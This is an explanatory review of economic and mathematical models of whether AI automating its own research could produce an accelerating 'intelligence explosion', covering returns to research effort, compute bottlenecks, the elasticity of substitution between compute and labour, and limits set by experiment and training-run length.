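The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing one of those tasks better therefore counts as a gain in efficiency.

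In this model, progress keeps speeding itself up only if AI quickly becomes both cheaper to run and able to do more of the research. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest. If AI becomes a thousand times cheaper to run, finished automated work piles up while the company waits for people to do the other 10%. Suppose instead AI learns to do 99% of the tasks but becomes no cheaper. The company no longer waits for people on most of the tasks they used to do, but it has to spread the same computing power over more automated tasks. Once computing power is the limit, automating more tasks adds little speed.

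Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. The efficiency version divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff at leading companies. AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and research staff grows about 2.4 times. The equation uses the logarithms of these figures, so r is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. If efficiency progress slowed by just over 6%, this r would fall to 1.

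The efficiency figure pools four estimates that differ a lot. Three of them concern training, but the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running them. The fourth is therefore the most relevant. It uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and gives an improvement of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.75.

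Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounted for 46% of the growth in time horizons. The rest came from more computing power for training, which a software-driven explosion wouldn't have. After adjusting for this, Tadepalli gets 3.45 for the capability version of r.

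The 95% ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew every input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both results were above 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges rest on poor data. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. If that is right, the important question is how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run, and new abilities get more attention than they deserve. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

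The capability estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. But an AI that can finish a month-long programming task might be unable to decide which of two research directions deserves a year's computing power, a decision that might take an expert an afternoon. If research contains many short tasks like this, the 3.45 figure overstates how fast capability is improving. The model also never reaches full automation, so it could underestimate progress by an AI that could do everything. It leaves out computing power for experiments too, and could overestimate progress by an AI that had to wait for computing power to run them.

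### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to speed itself up, while people still do much of the work. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. They estimate how strongly each step affects the next and multiply the estimates. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and the acceleration sustains itself.

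They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, they find that tripling computing power adds about seven points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so tripling research effort should triple efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the seven extra points must therefore be enough to triple research effort, which means about 15% more research effort per point.

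The estimate of how much each point actually adds to engineers' productivity comes from Anthropic. Its Claude Opus 4.8 model scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms would make research effort only 1.9 times as large, so each cycle of the loop would yield less than the one before.

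Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' tasks are also only part of research, so making engineers four times as productive increases total research effort less than fourfold. Both points suggest the true average is below 9%. The survey appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16-point difference exactly.

But an average can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

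The threshold is no more certain than the gain. The listed estimates of algorithmic progress include 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and ten times a year for the whole process of making a model. Using these instead of three in the same calculation gives thresholds of about 18% and 7%. Today's loop would be far too weak to reach the first but would already have passed the second. It is therefore a reasonable guess that feedback is currently too weak, but changing this one input can reverse that finding.

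Crossing the threshold might also bring only a brief burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was. Further gains in the same process save almost nothing, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues think such bursts are likely, because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of the work than others. They expect it to help most where results are easy to check.

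### What AI companies have measured

Several AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI does. The clearest is Anthropic's estimate of 26% for August 2026. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each and rated how far AI had automated them. It published the totals but not the categories or their ratings, so outsiders can't check whether the automated 26% includes the work that limits progress.

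Suppose AI did that 26% for free and the staff moved to the other 74%. They could then do about 1.35 times as much research (1 ÷ 0.74), far less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. The estimates differ partly because AI also helps people with work it can't do alone, and probably partly because the engineers were optimistic. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

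By the same arithmetic, the last tasks to be automated matter most. Automating half of the work would let the staff do twice as much, automating 90% would let them do ten times as much, and automating 99% would let them do up to a hundred times as much. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% took five months, but it adds less to research than going from 90% to 95% would. A company could report steady progress in automation for years and see most of the acceleration at the end.

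Figures for code are larger. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But writing code is only one step in testing an idea, and more lines don't necessarily mean better models.

Tests of research skill give mixed results. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choosing a project's next step, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Recent models also generally beat people given between eight and 40 hours to make programs faster or more efficient. But the same models solve few complex debugging problems, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. One automated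 system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

None of these figures can go straight into the growth equation. To estimate r for a company, researchers would need to know how quickly its software is improving and how it divides research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies publish almost nothing about their spending on those systems, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this share is now large, research effort has been growing much faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Unless software progress has sped up to match, each unit of effort is yielding less progress, and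 the 15% threshold is too low.

Even an accurate measurement of faster progress wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the loop's reproduction number as how strongly a gain in AI's research ability feeds back into later research, divided by how quickly that research gets harder. When this number is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. In the basic version of the model, a company that buys more computers or hires more people makes faster progress without changing the number. A loop that has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress at first. Burtsev therefore thinks researchers should measure how much each generation of AI helps to produce the next, rather than rely on the slope of a benchmark chart.

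The reproduction number can also be higher for the industry than for any single company. Suppose an improvement worth one unit leads to another 0.7 units at the company that made it and 0.4 units at a rival that reads its papers and hires its staff. Alone, each company has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains die away. But if both companies make an improvement worth one unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1 units, in the next round, and the gains grow. Someone who measured only the gains each company got from its own improvements could therefore conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, even though the two companies together had one that was strong enough.

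Ho and Whitfill argue that controlled experiments would be more useful than further analysis of past data. A company could, for example, randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare their discoveries. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what experiments could show in the next year or two. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, which AI can pick only up to a certain height. As long as AI can't do every part of the research, its returns will fall as it uses up the apples within reach. An experiment on today's AI could therefore find that progress fades, even if progress would keep speeding up with an AI that could reach the whole tree.

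## Can a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the loop?

The simple growth equation includes researchers but not the computers they use to test their ideas. If an AI company suddenly had a million AI researchers, it would still have the same number of chips. Some of those chips would be needed to run the researchers, and all their experiments would have to share the rest.

### What AI companies use their chips for

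In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models OpenAI never released. The pattern was similar at two smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took about 12% of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

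The OpenAI figure is rough. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was an accounting charge spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that this charge covered half the true cost, so it doubled the figure. Spending also overstates how much computation the experiments did, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors or restart failed jobs.

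Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The filing doesn't separate experiments from training. It says customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, so the company could have earned money from the chips it kept for research.

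The $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would have paid for 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as all the final runs combined. Whether 900 is a lot depends on how many ideas the company has and how large a test each one needs. An automated company would have many more ideas. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves the question of how best to divide computing power between the two to future research.

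### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research, the inputs are computing power for experiments, K, and research labour, L:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, and all three quantities equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) sets how much computing power matters compared with labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted average, and enough researchers could replace the computers altogether. If ρ is 0, it becomes K^α × L^(1−α). With equal weights, four times as many researchers then double the speed, and adding more can raise it without limit. If ρ is negative, extra researchers help less and less, and the speed approaches a ceiling. At minus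 infinity, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies the formula to a company whose chips stay fixed while AI supplies more and more labour. With ρ at −0.2, the labour term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the computing term is left, so with equal weights Y can't exceed 0.5^(1/−0.2), which is 2⁵, or 32. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. The table shows what the formula gives on the way there:

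| Research labour, compared with today | Speed at ρ = 0 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used the −0.4, which comes from a study of American factories, to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon fizzle out. Estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that which value in this range is right makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it matters sooner. With a thousand times as much labour, progress that used to take a year would take less than two weeks at ρ = 0 and five weeks at ρ = −0.2.

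A ceiling doesn't rule out a foom, but it makes the foom slow down. Suppose software quality would have taken 4.5 months to double, but unlimited AI researchers arrive at once. If ρ is −0.2, the first doubling now takes about four days. After that, more researchers can't raise the speed, and new ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling takes twice as long as the last, software improves 32-fold in a little over four months, and by then progress is no faster than before the researchers arrived. If ρ is −0.4, the first doubling takes 24 days, and an eightfold improvement takes five and a half months.

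The loop can also fade without any ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where ρ is 0. They estimate the weight of computing power at two-thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget (about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing) and some adjustments. With that weight, doubling the number of researchers alone increases research effort by only 26%, and progress speeds up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 3. Their central estimates of r are all well below 3, so the loop would fade.

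That calculation holds the number of experiments fixed. If every doubling of software quality also let the company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs would grow together, and r would again only have to be above 1. The dispute is therefore about both the value of ρ and what counts as a useful experiment.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by looking at what AI companies bought. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company buys more computing power per employee, and the size of the increase shows how easily it can replace one with the other. If H is the number of employees, w their wage and p the price of computing, then

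ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

The slope σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is 1 when ρ is 0. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If σ is 2, the company buys four times as much computing power per employee, and computing takes a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 41% more per employee, and the share shrinks.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. In the basic version, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, rising to 0.66 after allowing for doubtful data. Halving the relative price of computing was associated with a sixfold increase in computing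 power per employee. On this estimate, a large number of AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. A company that trains a model ten times as large needs ten times as much research computing to run the same number of these experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the left and right shoes. If σ is zero, more AI researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

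The answers differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment a hundredth the size of the largest run ends up costing ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing during these years. Judged by the price of computing, they were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if it could replace staff, but judged by the price of a large experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

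The pattern held when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, used only the years from 2020 or used only DeepMind's data. But pricing computing power differently cut the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, that would cap the speed-up in progress at about 300 times. The estimate of 2.58 is therefore less certain than its standard error suggests.

A more serious problem with the discouraging estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. When the calculation holds training computing constant, research computing is constant too, so only headcount can respond to prices. The real ratio changes.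 OpenAI's total stock of computing power was growing fast, yet it used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains.

The study clarifies the question but doesn't answer it. If useful experiments must grow with the largest models, better software doesn't increase the number of experiments, because it makes the experiments and the final training run more efficient in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, a software-driven explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause one.

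### Improvements that appear only in large runs

Some improvements do seem to need large experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with modern components replaced by older ones, and measured how much more computing power each needed to reach the same error. Most modern components saved less than half the computing power, and all the tested changes together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for untested improvements brought the small-scale total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

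They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes more training. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and if the trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to an early transformer would have brought a 352-fold gain. Dividing computing power better between larger networks and more training data would have multiplied that gain by another 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in all, or nearly twelve doublings, and these two changes supplied more than ten of them.

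During those years, the computing power used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions may therefore have come from a single invention whose benefit grew with computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, that part of the progress would have stopped. This quantifies the objection by Chan and colleagues that past estimates of r are too high for a software-driven explosion.

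It also makes software progress hard to define. Suppose a company keeps the same modern design and trains a larger model every year. Its algorithms seem to get 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. An economist who uses the first figure to calculate r could predict an explosion, while the second would give an r of zero.

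A fixed stock of chips could also prevent discoveries. An AI might invent something better than the transformer, test it in a small run, find little gain or even a loss, and drop it. But a company whose stock stopped growing today would still have enough computing power to run a few large tests, and it could benefit fully from any method that works at its present scale. It would lose only the gains that come from growing further.

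All this rests on a long extrapolation from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Better-tuned LSTMs might have done better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues also left out progress since 2023, including the training of models to reason at length. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better training data. It adds that some earlier forecasts underestimated how fast software was progressing, and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

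### Getting more from the same chips

An AI might avoid most large experiments by predicting their results from small ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, treats this possibility as a key point of disagreement about an intelligence explosion. Davidson argues that the past decade offers some support for it. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving. But a leading company's spending grew much faster than the world's, so it may have run as many large experiments as before. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the improvement came from the growth in scale.

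Researchers at OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2020, when they used fairly small runs to work out how to divide computing power between a larger network and more training data. Their advice worked well at the sizes they had tested but gave large models too little data, and a group at DeepMind corrected it two years later. This is the correction that Gundlach and colleagues value at 3.7-fold. Small runs were only part of the cause. The OpenAI group had also left some parameters out of their count and used an unsuitable training schedule, errors that a more careful researcher could have avoided without more chips.

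To sustain an explosion, an AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small training runs to large ones. If it learns to rely on runs a thousandth the size of the final one instead of a hundredth, it can run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. That is a large one-time gain. To get another tenfold increase, the AI would have to learn as much from runs a ten-thousandth the size of the final one.

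Choosing experiments better can also speed up progress only up to a limit. If one in 50 of a company's ideas works, an AI that recognised the good ones before testing could make progress up to 50 times as fast with the same number of tests. After that, it could go faster only by finding ideas that each brought a larger gain, or by running more tests on the same chips. It could run more tests by stopping bad runs early, writing faster code and keeping idle chips busy, but if the chips sit idle half the time, keeping them busy can at most double the number of tests.

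Because these gains multiply, a tenfold gain from smaller runs, a tenfold gain from better choices and a twofold gain from busier chips would make progress 200 times as fast, well above the ceiling of 32. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible for similar reasons. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If they're right, human talent alone could exceed the factory-based ceiling of 5.7. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the researchers had never seen such a company.

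Critics also say that the formula fits the past poorly. It treats the two inputs alike, so with ρ at −0.4 and a fixed staff, extra computing power could never have made progress more than about six times as fast. Computing power grew fourfold every year from 2012 to 2023, or about four-million-fold in total, while research staff grew far less. If the formula were right, staff would now be so scarce compared with computing power that extra chips would be almost worthless. Yet companies spend more on chips than on salaries and still complain of a chip shortage.

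Defenders of the formula can reply that K should stand for the number of large experiments a company can run, not its raw computing power. That number has changed much less, because final training runs have grown too. This answers the historical objection, but it assumes that experiments have to grow with the final run, which is the point in dispute.

The factory estimates may be a poor guide. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to 0, perhaps because factories take years to find methods that suit a new mix of workers and machines. AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks. They could also concentrate on the improvements that need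 the fewest large experiments, such as better scaffolding.

Davidson puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at 10–40% despite the shortage of computing power. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) in less than a year without more hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings, so a takeoff could fall far short of his definition and still count as a foom.

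### Trials that would settle the question

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. To find ρ, a company would have to randomise computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose, and also vary research labour separately. Suppose it gives several teams a tenth of their usual computing power for experiments, then gives half of those teams, chosen at random, ten times as much research labour in the form of AI. If computing power and labour have equal weights, the extra labour should make those teams 3.2 times as productive if ρ is 0, 2.2 times if it is −0.2 and 1.6 times if it is −0.4. The chips that run the AI would need a separate budget, or the company would be changing both inputs at once.

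The company would also have to judge the teams by how much their methods improve a large model. If it counted only gains in small runs, a team could score well with methods that fail at scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as a leading training run, so very few organisations could run such a test.

Another trial would measure how well an AI can predict large-scale results from small runs. A company could test a hundred new methods in small models, ask an AI to predict how each would do in a large one, and then train larger models to check. The larger runs should include a random sample of the methods that did badly in the small tests, because companies normally drop these and so don't learn how many would have worked at scale. The company could then repeat the trial with smaller and smaller test models to find the size at which the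 predictions stop being useful.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. A company could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, and see which change mattered more. If data matters more, the useful question is how much computing power an AI needs to produce and filter good data.

A month-long trial would probably make the shortage look worse than it is, because the teams would have little time to find methods that suit a lot of labour and few chips. It would also be hard to predict the effect of a millionfold increase in labour from that of a tenfold one. A company could address some of this by running the trial for a year and checking whether the teams with less computing power were catching up.

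## How does the length of each cycle limit the speed of takeoff?

An AI company with all the chips it wanted would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Suppose one cycle of its research takes 100 days. Researchers spend 60 of them thinking, writing code and analysing results, and the other 40 waiting for experiments to run. If an AI then does the researchers' work a thousand times faster, the 60 days shrink to about an hour and a half, but the experiments still take 40 days. The whole cycle runs about 2.5 times as fast, and speeding up the researchers' work further would make almost no difference.

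If experiments take up a share w of the original cycle, thinking becomes s times as fast and experiments become e times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − w)/s + w/e]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that they can only partly split between processors. If the experiments get no faster, e is 1 and the speed-up can't exceed 1/w, which is 2.5 in this example.

Fast thinking also makes shortening experiments more valuable. Cutting the experiments from 40 days to 20 would make the human company only 25% faster, because its cycle would go from 100 days to 80. The same cut would make the automated company twice as fast. The automated company would therefore put a lot of work into shortening its experiments, and they might soon take less than 40 days.

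*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with the same total computing power as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less calendar time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with very fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. Thinking time does matter, but the two effects needn't be the same size. In the 100-day example, researchers who thought ten times more slowly would lengthen the cycle by a factor of 6.4, while researchers who thought ten times faster would shorten it by a factor of only 2.2.

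A 40-day cycle allows nine rounds a year. The total gain over the year is 2.4-fold if each round improves the software by 10%, and 512-fold if each round doubles it.

### Why progress can't go to infinity in fixed steps

When r is above 1, the growth equation for automated research predicts infinite software quality by a definite date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote. The equation has this result because it assumes that every improvement speeds up research instantly. Ord replaces it with a model in which ability rises in steps, one for each pass round the loop. If Aₙ is the AI's ability after n cycles, f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next cycle and Tₙ is the length of the nth, then

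Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), and the time taken by n cycles is T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

Suppose every cycle takes three months, so the company completes four cycles in a year and forty in ten years. Each cycle adds a finite amount of ability, however large, so ability is still finite on any given date. The same is true if the cycles vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum, even one second.

An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over such sequences of steps. To meet it, the cycles have to shrink quickly. If they last one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. It grows slowly, since more than 12,000 cycles fit into the first ten months. If each cycle is instead half as long as the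 one before, all of them together take only two months.

The only other requirement is that ability eventually exceeds any given level, which even small gains can achieve. Ord proves that progress has an asymptote if and only if it meets both conditions. A huge gain per cycle can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. For example, there is no asymptote if the nth cycle lasts 1/n months, even if each cycle multiplies ability A by 2^A. Shortening the nth cycle to 1/n^1.01 months produces an asymptote, even if that cycle adds only 1/n to ability.

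If each cycle has a minimum length, progress can be faster than exponential without ever leading to an asymptote, a date at which quality becomes infinite. Suppose software improves twofold in the first three-month cycle, fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. After a year it is 32,768 times as good. The average time per doubling falls from three months in the first cycle to 11 days in the fourth and keeps falling towards zero, but each cycle still takes three months, so quality remains finite at every date. In the standard growth equation, which has no minimum cycle length, growth faster than exponential always leads to an asymptote.

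Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion from a continuous equation in which improvements start to help research only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the asymptote, but in the long run the total number of doublings is still multiplied by roughly r during each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, that total doubles about every six months. In the model, a company that had reached a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) would reach a millionfold gain six months later and a trillionfold gain six months after that. This is not a forecast, but it shows that growth can be extremely fast even without an asymptote.

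Some asymptotes are also less dramatic than they look. If an AI's success rate on a set of tasks climbs to 100%, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, even though the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, because it could go to infinity while the AI still lacked abilities that the tests don't measure.

### Fixed cycles and shrinking cycles

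In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose each doubling takes exactly one cycle, and the first cycle takes three months. The table compares cycles that shrink at this rate with cycles that stay the same length:

| Cycles completed | Gain in software quality | Time with three-month cycles | Time with shrinking cycles | Length of the latest shrinking cycle |
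|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 1 year | 8.3 months | 40 days |
| 8 | 256 times | 2 years | 11.1 months | 13 days |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 3 years | 12.0 months | 4.5 days |
| 20 | 1 million times | 5 years | 12.4 months | 12 hours |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 7.5 years | 12.5 months | 46 minutes |

On this schedule of shrinking cycles, infinitely many cycles would fit into 12.5 months, and the company would have to propose, build and test the thirtieth version in 46 minutes. Chan and colleagues' 76% describes how quickly quality doubles. Their calculation doesn't show that a company could shorten its training runs and tests at the same rate.

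Suppose the cycle shrinks as before but can't go below two weeks. The first seven cycles take 10.7 months, and every later one takes two weeks. The company reaches the millionfold gain after about 17 months instead of 12, and the billionfold gain after 21. Once cycles reach this minimum, progress stops speeding up but remains extremely fast.

Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially while automation shortened the cycle. Once the cycle could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until the possible improvements began to run out.

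### How long a training run takes

The longest step in today's digital loop is the training run for a new frontier model, which takes about three months or more. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 40% a year.

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer, because a company that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods it has at the start. A rival that starts later can use better ones and finish at the same time with a better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this argument to predict that runs would stay below 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the limit is about nine months.

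A simple calculation gives the same answer. Suppose the model has to be ready on a certain date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years starts L years before the deadline, so the useful computation it does is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training runs would reach that length around May 2027 if they kept getting longer at the same rate, though Epoch AI's range for the date is August 2025 to September 2029.

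By the same formula, a company in a hurry can cut a run from 8.6 months to four and still do about 80% as much useful computation. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month, because the methods in a longer run would be badly out of date by the end. Three months is therefore a reasonable figure for the start of a takeoff but probably too long for the rest of it.

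### Shortening the wait

A company can use better training methods to save time. If a new method halves the computation that training takes, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, train a better model in the same time, or do some of each. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in efficiency, which a company could use to make runs a third as long and put the remaining tenfold gain towards a more capable model.

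Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. Its central guess is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve the length of the training run, which uses up a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The percentage delay is greater if the feedback loop is stronger. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, research becomes twice as fast after only 2.6 doublings, so one extra doubling adds 39%.

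Long training runs would slow a sudden takeoff more, because the company wouldn't have had time to shorten them first. The same note simulates a company that automates all its research just after a 100-day training run, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. In one version, software quality goes to infinity in five months if the company can apply improvements without retraining, and in 16 months if it has to retrain. If training runs have already been shortened to 30 days, the 16 months falls to ten. Software quality can reach infinity only because the simulation feeds improvements into training continuously, with no minimum cycle length. The comparison between five, ten and 16 months is more useful than the exact figures.

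Forethought argues that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. Ord thinks it would hit a minimum first, and the way training works supports him. A training run adjusts the network in many small steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. A 100-day run with a million steps spends 8.6 seconds on each. More chips can share the work of a step, but exchanging their results also takes time. If no step can take less than a second, a million of them take at least 11.6 days, however many chips the company has. Faster chips or a method that needs fewer steps would lower this minimum, but no known method would remove it.

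The company could avoid most of the wait by improving a model it has already trained. Further training on particular tasks takes much less time than a full run, and changing the model's scaffolding can take seconds. Ord doubts that these quick loops would achieve much on their own. An AI that kept redesigning its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. The company could still make such gains in the months between full training runs, and they might be large enough to shorten the next run.

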